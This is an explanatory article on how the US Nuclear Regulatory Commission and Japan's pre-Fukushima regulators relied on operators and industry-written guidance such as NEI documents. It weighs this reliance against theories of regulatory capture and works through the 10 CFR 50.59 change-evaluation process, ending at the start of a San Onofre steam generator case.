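# Nuclear regulators' reliance on operators' expertise and industry-written guidance

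## Who writes nuclear safety rules and who knows the plants

Government agencies regulate nuclear safety by licensing nuclear power plants, setting rules for building and running them, and inspecting them for compliance. The operators, the companies that hold the licences, have primary responsibility for safety and know their own plants far better than any agency does. Regulators therefore depend on them for data and calculations, and often for the text of the technical guidance on how to comply with a rule. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regularly accepts guidance that the industry's trade association drafted. In Japan, where the formal arrangement was similar in many ways, regulators deferred to operators for years before an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the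 industry had captured the regulators.

### Which American rules bind

US nuclear safety rules rest on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in which Congress made the protection of public health and safety a condition of any reactor licence. The NRC, an independent five-member commission that opened in 1975, applies the act. Its regulations, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, bind every operator they cover. Many of them require a result but leave much of the engineering open. For example, a plant must be able to withstand a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power from the grid and from its own generators, but the regulation does not specify every calculation an operator would use to show that its plant can.

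Guidance fills that gap. In a regulatory guide, NRC staff describe one or more methods they accept for meeting a regulation. *Regulatory Guides* (2022), the NRC's internal directive on these documents, allows operators to use another method if they demonstrate that it satisfies the regulation. Staff who draft a guide write "should", and keep "shall" and "must" for quoting or citing an actual requirement.

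Each plant also has its own licensing basis, the set of requirements and written commitments that bind it. If an operator asks the NRC to write a regulatory guide into that basis as a requirement, the guide is no longer optional at that plant.

Although the guides are optional, whoever writes an accepted method has written something close to a rule. An operator that follows a guide need not prove that the method works, as it would if it used its own. Most companies will probably follow the guide because it costs less, and the NRC also counts the savings in its own staff time as an advantage. A guide also constrains the agency somewhat. If the staff decide that a method is no longer acceptable and withdraw it, the withdrawal may amount to backfitting, the application of a new or changed requirement to a plant already licensed, and the NRC must satisfy a separate set of rules before it can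 do that.

### Consensus standards and trade-association guidance

The NRC's staff write some of these methods themselves and use regulatory guides to endorse others written outside the agency. Endorsing a document means accepting it as a way to comply, with or without exceptions and clarifications. The NRC lists consensus standards and industry guidance as separate kinds of document that its staff may endorse, because they are developed differently. A consensus standard comes from a body such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose rules require open participation, a balance of interests on the drafting committee and a right of appeal. Operators and manufacturers sit on such committees, but so do regulators and insurers. In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress told federal agencies to use standards of this kind where they can. The NRC's regulation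 on codes and standards goes further and makes parts of the society's boiler and pressure vessel code mandatory.

Unlike a consensus standards body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) is the US nuclear industry's trade association and exists to advance its members' interests. Its guidance on complying with NRC rules may draw on much of the same engineering talent as a consensus standard, but people outside the industry have no right to help draft it or to appeal the result. They can comment later, when the NRC publishes its own draft guide. The NRC's review therefore matters more, because anyone with an opposing interest may not have examined the text before the NRC receives it.

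### The Japanese bodies

Before the accident, Japan split nuclear regulation between two bodies. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the main regulator, was responsible for enforcing safety rules against the utilities, and the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), an advisory body, wrote the safety guidelines. Neither was independent of the promotion of nuclear power. According to *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018), NISA began as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which actively promoted the industry, and the NSC began inside the Science and Technology Agency, which dated from the 1950s and had also helped promote it. Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired the parliamentary inquiry, so he is defending his own findings, though NISA's place in the ministry is a matter of public record.

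The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, belonged to the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' joint association and the nearest Japanese counterpart to NEI. According to Kurokawa and Ninomiya, TEPCO lobbied through the federation against new requirements because it feared they would interfere with operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. They also write that NISA tacitly let operators choose whether to take any countermeasures against severe accidents, so these voluntary measures had no binding rule above them, unlike American regulatory guides. The government replaced both regulatory bodies with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012.

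### Why operators know more

A nuclear operator knows more about its plant than the regulator does, a gap economists call information asymmetry. The operator holds the plant's design calculations and drawings, records of later modifications, and decades of maintenance histories and test results. It employs people who have spent much of their careers on the same machines, and it can ask the reactor's designer for information it lacks. The regulator sees what operators submit, what its inspectors notice and what companies must report. It can demand more information, but it has to know what to ask for.

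*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models a legislature deciding whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm knows what each policy would do, and the agency can learn this only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the outcomes are to what the firm wanted. A tougher regulator could have less to learn from, because when the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in self-regulation for fear that the agency will exploit the investment. Real nuclear regulators have other ways to learn. The NRC, for example, has its own research office and inspects plants directly, so the model is better evidence that complexity favors the firm than of how much it does.

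### Using that knowledge, for and against

A regulator that ignored what operators know would write worse rules. For example, testing a plant's emergency diesel generators with too many cold starts can wear them out, and the plant's mechanics are likely to notice first. Operators also know which checks they can carry out with the reactor running and which would force a shutdown. An agency that reproduced all of the industry's engineering would need a staff to match the industry's, which somebody would have to pay for, and its calculations might be no better. *Making Good Financial Regulation*, which concerns banks' influence on their rules, accepts that rule-makers need industry's input to write sensible policy and that some influence is inevitable, but it objects to disproportionate influence.

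The case against relying on operators starts from the same facts. Operators choose what to submit and how to frame it. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, argues that regulated companies dominate the presentation of information to agencies, which makes officials who sincerely want to protect the public more likely to adopt the industry's preferred policies. Operators also have an incentive to spend too little on safety, because they pay for safety measures today, while neighbours and the state would bear much of the cost of a large accident. An operator's engineers may be entirely honest about the condition of a pump and still lean toward the cheaper answer when judging how much safety margin is enough.

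The two cases largely involve different kinds of dependence. When a regulator relies on an operator for facts, it accepts the operator's measurements, such as how often a valve failed or how high the sea wall stands. It can check these by sending an inspector, repeating a test or comparing the plant with a similar one. When it relies on the industry for methods, it accepts a way of drawing conclusions from facts, including which earthquakes to consider and which combinations of failures to dismiss as too unlikely. Methods include judgements about acceptable risk. A mistaken method also gives wrong results at every plant that uses it, possibly for decades before an accident exposes it. The argument from accuracy is therefore much weaker for methods than for facts, because in methods the industry's expertise is hard to separate from its interests.

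Relying on operators' expertise is different from regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's. A regulator could take nearly all its facts and most of its methods from operators and still hold them to a standard that protects the public. A captured regulator could have excellent laboratories of its own but never act on their results because the industry's allies in the legislature control its budget.

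### Theories of capture

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler proposed in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state has the power to coerce, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from it: cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures that hamper substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Under this theory, the public seldom stops such arrangements because each voter loses little by them and has little reason to follow the subject.

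Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were stricter where railway hauls were short, and trucks threatened the railways most on those routes. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that legislatures acting in the public interest might have produced the same pattern, because states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy trucks do less harm on empty roads. They also object that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. That objection has some force for nuclear power, because a meltdown ruins the operator as well as its neighbours.

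Stigler's account fits nuclear safety badly, because critics usually complain that a nuclear regulator's rules were too weak or came too late, and hardly ever that they shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture, in which organised firms make regulation less robust than the legislature intended, or than the public interest would recommend, whether in its wording, application or enforcement. They treat capture as a matter of degree, calling it weak where the public is still better off with the captured rules than with none, and strong where the public would be better off scrapping the rules or completely replacing the policy and the agency.

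Later writers have described capture among officials who take no favours. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, examines American bank regulators before the crash of 2007–2008 and suggests that officials lean toward the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they rank above themselves, and people in their social circle. In 2010, staff from a new consumer-protection bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive mistook a bank regulator's employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

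Information can have a similar effect. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on "information capture", in which interest groups inundate an agency with complex material that the law obliges it to consider. He also cites Nicholas Bagley on agencies that act in good faith but lack the means to review firms' information sceptically, a description that would largely fit a nuclear regulator short of specialists. Kwak concedes that usually nobody can show that cultural capture decided an outcome, since an official with industry-friendly beliefs can give respectable reasons for them, and the reasons may be good. His evidence for the three channels of cultural capture comes from finance and from experiments in psychology and economics, not from nuclear regulation.

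### Evidence that would tell reliance from capture

Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture far too easily. They cite a letter of 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against seeking to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would come round to the railways' view as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. It proves what one lawyer expected. On Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it should then supply:

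- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that a rule benefits operators, or that they had a motive for wanting it, does not meet this standard. Housing a regulator in the ministry that promotes the industry is grounds for suspicion, as is a revolving door between the regulator and the industry, but a finding would still need a record of what the industry did and what changed as a result.

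The hardest part of showing capture is choosing a standard to judge it by. Engstrom (2013) notes that any claim of capture depends on a difficult counterfactual, and *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* reports that scholars have not found an objective way to identify capture. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from statutes. For the NRC that means protection of health and safety, which is a broad standard but still a meaningful one. Nuclear regulation also provides unusually good evidence for the counterfactual: a regulator's earlier drafts, its technical staff's recommendations, and the requirements that other countries imposed on similar reactors over the same years. Letters, meeting minutes and lobbying records can then show whether operators pushed for the weaker version.

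Shapiro would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts what regulated companies propose, and leave the agency to defend its choices. He reasons that legislatures generally tell safety agencies to protect the public as far as is reasonable, while companies generally want lighter rules. This test can detect capture even without evidence of intent, but it would also flag an agency that endorses industry drafts year after year because they are good. A long run of endorsements of nuclear guidance is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is far from proof of capture.

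Judging the reliance itself also requires evidence of what the regulator could do without the operator's help. Relevant evidence includes whether its staff ran confirmatory analyses, which are their own calculations or tests to check those submitted by operators, and whether they amended or refused industry texts on grounds they had worked out themselves. A regulator that does these things is using the industry's expertise, but one that cannot do them is dependent on it. That dependence is dangerous, but it becomes capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if the industry exploits it to shape rules in its own favor.

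Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases. Officials who have come to share the operators' outlook may fail the public and benefit the industry without anyone intending it. Under the strict definition, this is not capture. The risk to people who live near the plant is the same either way, but the distinction matters for reforming the agency, because limits on lobbying will do little if the problem is that everyone the regulator listens to learned the subject in the same place.

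## How the NRC endorses an industry-written document

An NEI document has no official standing until NRC staff endorse it, in a regulatory guide or sometimes in a letter. The staff can also send it back for changes.

### From a need to a final guide

Under Management Directive 6.6, the NRC's internal directive on regulatory guides, the process begins when one of the agency's technical offices sees a need for guidance. The need may arise from a new regulation, a change in technology, or a new standard that the staff might endorse. The office names a technical lead, who writes a draft guide and a regulatory analysis explaining why the NRC should issue it. If the industry has already written the method, the draft can be short, because the staff only have to identify NEI's document and state their reservations.

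Other NRC offices with a stake in the subject review the draft guide, and the agency's lawyers check that it is consistent with the law. The NRC then announces the draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments. The technical lead decides how long the comment period lasts, typically 30, 45 or 60 days. The lead must answer the comments in writing and record any resulting changes. If the changes are significant, the offices and lawyers review the guide again before the NRC issues it.

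Outside experts may or may not review the guide. Congress created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to advise the NRC on reactor hazards, and its members have experience in fields such as risk assessment, materials science and reactor operations. NRC staff are supposed to offer the committee each new or revised guide, but it can decline. Bailey (2026) recorded in a June memo that the committee had declined to review one document because it did not address a "unique, novel, or noteworthy topic", and that the committee wanted to see a draft guide on risk measures only after the public had commented.

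The Committee to Review Generic Requirements, an internal NRC body, checks for backfitting. It normally reviews a draft guide only when the staff ask, but the staff must involve it if a commenter makes a valid, documented claim that the guide would impose a backfit. A commenter who thinks a guide is too lenient can expect a written answer, but the directive does not require any committee to consider the complaint. The procedure therefore protects operators from overly strict guidance somewhat better than it protects the public from weak guidance.

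A document counts as endorsed only if the NRC staff have evaluated it, found all or part of it acceptable, and described it in the section of the guide that contains their official positions. A mention in the list of references does not count. The definition does not specify how the staff should evaluate the document, so an evaluation could mean reworking its examples or just reading it closely.

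### What endorsement changes

An operator that uses an endorsed method does not have to prove that the method works, but it must still show that it applied the method correctly. NRC staff can refer to a guide in licensing, inspection and enforcement, but departing from a guide is not in itself a violation.

The NRC can endorse a method more easily than it can withdraw the endorsement. After the NRC revises a guide, operators can keep using the earlier version, so an improved method reaches only the plants whose operators choose to adopt it. The NRC's directive bars staff from withdrawing a guide if doing so would be a backfit they cannot justify. Justifying a backfit generally means showing that it would improve safety substantially and that the improvement is worth the cost, unless the plant needs the change to provide adequate protection or meet an existing requirement. The staff could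 therefore doubt a method but have to leave it in place because the gain from replacing it is too small or too hard to prove.

The 2022 directive also lengthened the interval between routine reviews of the NRC's guides from five years to ten, in line with a 2016 note on making the reviews more efficient. Staff can review a guide sooner if inspectors find a problem, a member of the public complains or NEI revises the document the guide endorses. These triggers make the longer interval less worrying for guides in heavy use, but they help less when a method has weaknesses nobody has noticed, which may go unexamined until the scheduled review.

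### NEI 22-05, from publication to guide

One recent endorsement concerns 10 CFR 50.59, the regulation that determines which changes an operator may make to its plant without asking the NRC first. The NRC wrote the regulation's criteria for traditional licences, mostly for light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. NEI 96-07 explains how to apply those criteria at today's plants. Some newer designs are cooled by molten salt or gas instead. Their developers can apply for a licence by a newer method that relies much more on probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage a reactor core or release radioactivity. The criteria in 50.59 may not readily fit such a licence.

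In January 2024 NEI published *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)*, or NEI 22-05, which sets out nine criteria to use at these plants in place of those in the regulation. A notice at the front disclaims any warranty of accuracy and any liability for damages, so the operator remains answerable even if it follows the text exactly. The NRC's draft guide, DG-1439, is dated July 2025. The agency announced it on 8 August, and the 30-day comment period closed on 8 September. According to the agency's notice in the Federal Register, the final version, Regulatory Guide 1.261, became available on 11 June 2026, about two years and five months after NEI's document.

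Unlike most guides, which help an operator comply with a regulation, this one helps an operator get permission to follow NEI's nine criteria instead. The operator needs an exemption from all or part of 10 CFR 50.59 and a licence condition that puts the criteria into effect, so the NRC decides again for each plant before the operator uses the method. Once the licence condition is in place, the criteria bind that operator. The staff expected that a new set of regulations for advanced reactors, then in preparation, would accommodate the method without an exemption.

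The final guide endorses NEI 22-05 subject to clarifications. In the draft, the NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025), the staff made these:

- The document also applies to an operator whose combined licence, which covers both building and running a plant, refers to a reactor design that the NRC certified separately, provided that the design's developer used the same NEI methods.
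- NEI refers readers to older guidance on the meaning of "design basis". That guidance reflects light-water reactors and covers a somewhat broader set of equipment, so operators should read it with caution.
- NEI's definition of "safety analysis" limits other key terms to design-basis accidents, the accidents that a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle. The staff accepted this because the nine criteria also address other events. They added that operators would need further controls, such as a reliability programme, and that they expected more guidance on maintaining the risk models.
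- NEI's passage on fire protection describes a licence condition that the NRC no longer considers necessary at newer plants. An operator without that condition may be able to use NEI 22-05 for changes to its fire protection, if its risk assessment properly includes internal fires.
- The staff made "no specific findings on the rationale used to develop the evaluation criteria", which NEI explains in an appendix.

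None of these changes any of the nine criteria. The last is the most important for judging the review, because the staff accepted NEI's test for which plant changes need NRC approval but took no position on NEI's argument for that test. The staff may well have had sound reasons of their own, and they explained why they accepted one of NEI's definitions, but the draft contains no separate derivation of the criteria that an outsider could check.

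The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* for the draft compared only two options. If the NRC issued no guide, each operator would propose its own approach and the staff would review each one separately, possibly with excessive costs and delays. If it issued the guide, everyone could work from the same text. The staff's choice to issue the guide was reasonable, although they put no dollar figure on either option. They did not consider writing their own criteria, and that comparison would have shown what the agency gained or lost by starting from the industry's text.

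### Three NEI documents on one licensing route

NEI 22-05 applies only to plants whose operators have already used two other NEI documents. Each of the three documents covers one step on the same route to a licence, and the NRC has endorsed them all.

| NEI document | Step it covers | Date of NEI's text | NRC endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEI 18-04, Revision 1 | Choosing which accidents to analyse, classifying equipment and judging whether the plant has enough layers of protection | August 2019 | Regulatory Guide 1.233, June 2020 |
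| NEI 21-07, Revision 1 | Writing up the results in the safety analysis report | February 2022 | Regulatory Guide 1.253, March 2024 |
| NEI 22-05, Revision 0 | Deciding which later changes need NRC approval | January 2024 | Regulatory Guide 1.261, June 2026 |

Each step uses the results of the one before. According to NEI's summary of the route, an applicant following NEI 18-04 uses the risk assessment to identify families of accident sequences and estimate how often each would occur and how much harm it would do. The applicant then compares these estimates with a target that relates frequency to consequences, and classifies equipment by its role in keeping accidents within the target. NEI 21-07 sets out how to report these results, and under NEI 22-05 the operator judges later changes against that report. If the method in NEI 18-04 led applicants to overlook an important kind of accident,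 the report would probably omit it too, and an operator could later make a change that increased its likelihood without the NRC's approval.

The risk assessment has to meet a consensus standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, and reviewers check the assessment by following another NEI document, NEI 20-09. When the NRC published its draft guide on NEI 22-05, it had endorsed the standard only for trial use. The agency endorses a method for trial use when it thinks pilot applications would best resolve the method's technical issues.

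The NRC reviewed the three documents separately, and its staff wrote their own guidance on parts of an application that the NEI series does not cover. Applicants may also use a different approach. But an operator that has based its licence on NEI 18-04 would probably find it expensive to switch, and the NRC would find it hard to withdraw the first guide without affecting the other two.

Taxpayers paid for some of this work. NEI 18-04 grew out of the Licensing Modernization Project, which nuclear utilities led and paid for jointly with the US Department of Energy. The department also supported the industry-led project behind NEI 22-05. The NRC's analysis mentions both arrangements but gives no amounts. The department's job includes promoting nuclear power, which Congress separated from regulation in 1974, so its support did not bring in a party with an interest in stricter rules. NEI has also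 asked the NRC to waive its fees for reviewing some documents, including two 2021 revisions on cyber security, citing a waiver the agency had granted in January 2020.

### What becomes of the NRC's objections

With other documents, NEI has rewritten its text and the NRC has then dropped its objections. NEI 15-03 concerns technical specifications, the operating limits in a plant's licence, that turn out to be too weak to protect the plant. For example, an engineer may find that an old calculation underestimated how much fuel an emergency diesel generator uses, so the amount the licence requires would not run it for long enough. The operator can adopt a stricter limit immediately, but it normally also has to apply to the NRC to correct the licence. NRC staff complained in a draft guide of July 2018 that some operators had greatly delayed the application or wrongly concluded that they did not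 need one. The staff circulated the draft again for a meeting with NEI as *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Ensure Plant Safety* (2019).

The staff proposed to endorse Revision 2 of NEI 15-03 with exceptions and clarifications. They objected to NEI's description of an inadequate specification and to its use of a concept from another NEI document that they had not endorsed. They also disputed NEI's statement that no binding requirement defined "timely" correction. The staff pointed out that the NRC's quality-assurance rules require "prompt" correction, and said operators should typically finish by the end of the next refuelling outage, the periodic shutdown for loading fresh fuel, unless complex analysis or changes to the plant justified taking longer.

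NEI submitted Revision 3, *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2020), in April 2020. According to the NRC's notice announcing the final guide, also titled *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2020), the staff removed all their exceptions and clarifications after deciding that the new text addressed them. Revision 3 no longer cites the unendorsed document or says that "timely" has no binding definition, but it does not include the refuelling-outage benchmark. It still calls for a timeline "commensurate with the safety significance of the issue", although the staff had argued in their draft that timeliness involved more than safety significance.

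Operators were still required to make corrections promptly, and the NRC could enforce that requirement. But NEI had addressed the staff's objection by deleting the disputed sentence, without adopting the deadline the staff wanted. When the NRC endorsed the revised text in Regulatory Guide 1.239 in December 2020, it also withdrew its own 1998 letter on the subject, replacing guidance it had written itself with an endorsement of an industry text.

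Public comment did little to test this outcome. The revised draft drew two submissions, both in favor of issuing it. One came from NEI. The other, *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-18797* (Mann, 2020), was submitted on behalf of a task force of reactor owners' groups that had helped develop NEI 15-03. This was a single guide on a narrow subject, and the 2018 draft had already gone through a comment period. Still, a comment period provides little independent scrutiny if nobody outside the industry has the time and knowledge to respond.

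The NRC has also turned down an NEI document, but only temporarily. NEI 13-10 helps operators decide how to protect their digital equipment against cyber attack. The industry prepared the first version "with input and guidance" from the NRC, according to NEI's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2014). In February 2017 NEI asked the NRC staff to endorse Revision 5. The staff replied in a July letter, *Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10, “Cyber Security Control Assessments,” Revision 5* (2017), that they could not accept it until NEI made changes.

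The main problem was that NEI had replaced "safety" with "safety-related", which has a narrower technical meaning. Under the new wording, operators would have left certain equipment out of the category with the most direct bearing on safety. Operators rely on this equipment in accidents that the main accident chapter of the safety analysis report does not analyse, and the staff thought a successful attack on it could do significant harm. The staff told NEI to restore the old term, supplied a definition of safety functions and enclosed a marked-up copy of the document.

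This refusal is better evidence of independent judgement than a long list of endorsements would be, because the staff worked out how a small change of wording would affect a plant and rejected it for that reason. But they relied partly on the industry's earlier work. The NRC's *Documents Supporting the Review of Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10* lists their sources, which included the regulations, the NRC's own regulatory guide, and NEI 08-09, the industry's guidance on cyber security plans.

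NEI's next version, Revision 6, is dated 31 August 2017, and the NRC (2017) accepted it by letter on 7 September, too soon for a 30-day comment period on the finished text. The agency also accepted Revision 7 by letter, in May 2022. Sampson (2022) noted in *NRC Review of NEI 13-10, Cyber Security Control Assessments, Revision 7* that this acceptance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn agencies' rules. The act defines a rule broadly enough to include guidance that nobody has to follow, and Regulatory Guides 1.239 and 1.261 are also rules under it.

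The NRC can also accept only part of a document. In 2012 it approved all but two sections of NEI 10-04, which helps operators identify the systems covered by the agency's cyber security rule.

### Engineering codes and the federal policy on standards

An endorsed NEI document has a different legal status from the engineering codes in 10 CFR 50.55a. In that regulation, the NRC names particular editions of American Society of Mechanical Engineers codes for designing, inspecting and testing components, and adds its own conditions. This incorporation by reference makes the named parts of the codes as binding as the regulation's own text. The NRC has to amend the regulation to adopt a new edition, and an operator generally needs the agency's authorisation before departing from the code.

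In the draft guide on NEI 22-05, NRC staff explained the status of other documents that an endorsed text cites. Operators must comply with a cited document if a regulation incorporates it, and may rely on it if a regulatory guide endorses it. Otherwise, it has no official standing, though an operator can still try to justify using it.

Incorporation gives the engineering society's committees more power over operators than NEI has, but those committees have to follow stricter rules. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act requires agencies to use consensus standards unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that uses something else must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget.

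That office's Circular A-119, last revised in January 2016, explains how agencies should apply the act. Under the circular, a consensus body should be open and balanced, offer due process and a right of appeal, and reach general agreement, which need not be unanimous. The NRC's directive makes senior managers responsible for complying with the circular when their staff prepare guides.

NEI does not appear to qualify, because outsiders have no right to take part in its drafting or to appeal. The act therefore neither requires the NRC to prefer NEI's documents nor forbids it to endorse them. The circular allows for private standards from other sources, and some NEI guidance, such as advice on when to apply for a licence amendment, may not count as a technical standard.

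It is hard to establish how many NEI documents the NRC has endorsed. The NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, part of its public list of guides, gives no total. Of the seven guides and drafts it listed between numbers 1.261 and 1.271 in September 2026, only the entry for 1.261 names an NEI document. But counting by title is unreliable, because the title of Regulatory Guide 1.239, which also endorses an NEI document, does not mention NEI. A count of regulatory guides would also miss documents that NRC staff accepted by letter, such as NEI 13-10 in 2017.

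## Industry guidance on plant changes that need no NRC approval

Operators replace pumps, reroute pipes and rewrite procedures throughout a plant's life. 10 CFR 50.59, which dates from 1962, lets them make most of these changes without NRC approval. The regulation covers the plant and procedures as they appear in the operator's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows that it can withstand specified accidents. An operator needs a licence amendment if a change would alter the plant's technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. NRC staff review a change in advance and write up their reasons only if it needs an amendment, and only then can members of the public request a hearing.

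According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), operators carry out about 475 brief checks, called screenings, and five full evaluations per reactor each year, or about 49,000 nationwide. NRC staff guidance notes that most operators follow procedures based on NEI 96-07. NEI 22-05 is the alternative for newer designs.

### Origins of NEI 96-07

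The industry wrote its first guide to the regulation, NSAC-125, in 1989. The NRC (1997) considered its process generally sound but could not endorse the guide because parts of it, including its treatment of increases in the probability or consequences of accidents, did not match the regulation. Many operators used it anyway. In 1996 NEI turned it into NEI 96-07 with minor changes.

In March 1998 the NRC's commissioners told the staff to revise the regulation so that operators could make changes involving "minimal increases" in probability or consequences without approval. The agency issued the revision in October 1999, but it would not take effect until 90 days after the NRC approved guidance on it. NEI submitted a final draft of that guidance, *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), in February 2000. NEI had already responded to one round of NRC comments, and it pressed for a draft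 regulatory guide by the end of March because it had scheduled an industry workshop for April. The NRC endorsed the guidelines, numbered NEI 96-07, Revision 1, in Regulatory Guide 1.187 that November.

NEI called its text a refinement of longstanding industry practice. On accident probability and consequences, the NRC appears to have moved the regulation toward what operators were already doing. NRC staff also influenced NEI's text. For example, when they proposed tying the term "design function" to the safety analysis report, NEI called the idea helpful and changed its definition.

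### Screening and evaluation

An operator applies NEI 96-07 after its engineers have concluded that a change is safe. NEI describes the regulation as a threshold for regulatory review, "not the final determination of safety". The operator then takes these steps:

1. It checks whether a more specific regulation governs the change. Security plans, emergency plans and maintenance, for example, have their own rules. A change to the technical specifications goes straight to an application for an amendment.
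2. It screens the change by asking whether there would be an adverse effect on a design function, on how the plant performs or controls that function, or on an analysis showing that the plant will perform it. If not, the operator can go ahead.
3. It evaluates any adverse change against the eight criteria, in writing.
4. It keeps the evaluation on file and reports the change to the NRC, which receives these reports every two years.

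Suppose the safety analysis report says that a valve closes within ten seconds. A replacement that closes just as quickly would normally need no evaluation, but one that took twelve seconds would. The operator would then need NRC approval if the change would:

- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident in the safety analysis report;
- more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
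- more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident in the report;
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
- make possible an accident of a different type;
- make possible a malfunction with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactivity, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
- depart from a method of analysis that the report relies on.

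Nearly all changes stop at screening. An anonymous commenter on a 2016 draft of the regulatory guide pointed out that the test of an "adverse" effect came from NEI, and asked the NRC to require an evaluation of every modification to equipment needed for a design function. NRC staff refused because a change with no adverse effect cannot meet any of the criteria, they said, so evaluating it would always give the same answer. They also rejected the commenter's claim that inspectors had no procedure for checking screenings. The procedure tells inspectors to consider reviewing 12 to 25 screenings and 6 to 12 evaluations.

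The staff's logic holds as long as the operator is right that a change has no adverse effect. If the operator is wrong, the change gets no further evaluation, and an inspector is unlikely to notice. Inspections take place every three years. At the Inspector General's averages, a reactor would produce about 1,425 screenings and 15 evaluations in that time, so inspectors could read up to 80% of the evaluations but less than 2% of the screenings. Choosing the most important ones helps, but inspectors have to recognise which those are.

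### A number for "minimal"

Four of the criteria depend on the word "minimal", which the regulation does not define. For some kinds of change NEI sets a qualitative limit. An operator cannot call an increase in the likelihood of a malfunction minimal, for example, if the change departs from the standards in the NRC's general design criteria. For accident consequences, which NEI takes to mean radiation doses, the limit is numerical. As the NRC quotes the test, an increase in the calculated dose is minimal if it meets both of these conditions:

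- The increase is no more than 10% of the difference between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit.
- The new dose does not exceed the guideline for that accident in the Standard Review Plan, the manual NRC staff use to review applications.

If a plant's calculated dose is already above the guideline, an increase of up to 0.1 rem counts as minimal. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose.)

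NEI (2011) gave an example in a draft appendix for newer plants. A change would raise the calculated dose from 2.5 to 4.7 rem. The limit is 25 rem and the guideline is 6.3 rem. The margin is 25 − 2.5 = 22.5 rem, and the operator can add up to 10% of it, or 2.25 rem. The change passes because the increase is 2.2 rem and the new dose is below the guideline. The draft mistakenly subtracts the new dose, rather than the current dose, from the limit. An operator that copied this error would calculate an allowance of only 2.03 rem and conclude that the change fails.

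Because the test uses the current dose, each increase becomes the starting point for the next. If the operator in this example always took the largest increase allowed, the results would be:

| Change | Dose before (rem) | 10% of remaining margin (rem) | Highest dose allowed (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.50 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| Second | 4.75 | 2.03 | 6.30 (the guideline; the 10% test alone would allow 6.78) |
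| Third | 6.30 | 1.87 | 6.30 (no increase allowed) |

Under the 10% test alone, the margin after *n* such changes would be 22.5 × 0.9ⁿ rem. Seven changes would use up just over half of it, and no number of changes would use up all of it. But the guideline stops the increases at the second change. In this example, NEI's percentage sets the size of each step, but a figure from the NRC's own manual sets the ceiling. For a plant already above its guideline, the only ceiling is the regulatory limit, but the steps are so small that going from 8 rem to 25 would take 170 of them.

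The guideline also matters in a dispute over what counts as an accident. NEI's definition includes fires, floods, station blackouts and milder disturbances called transients. Kurt Schaefer, another commenter on the 2016 draft, argued that this would let operators judge common events by the looser dose limits meant for rare accidents. NRC staff disagreed because the Standard Review Plan sets lower guidelines for some likelier events, and NEI's test incorporates them. For a ruptured steam generator tube, for example, the guideline is 10% of the regulatory limit for doses to the thyroid.

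### San Onofre's steam generators

The operator calculates the dose used in this test, and the other criteria also depend on its analysis. At the San Onofre plant in California, the analysis behind a major replacement was wrong. Southern California Edison installed new steam generators, made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, in Unit 2 in January 2010 and Unit 3 a year later. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of tubes and boils the water around them to drive the turbine. Edison applied 10 CFR 50.59 and concluded that it needed a licence amendment only for related changes to its technical specifications, such as the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes. This was normal practice. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and that six replacements had followed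 a licence amendment.

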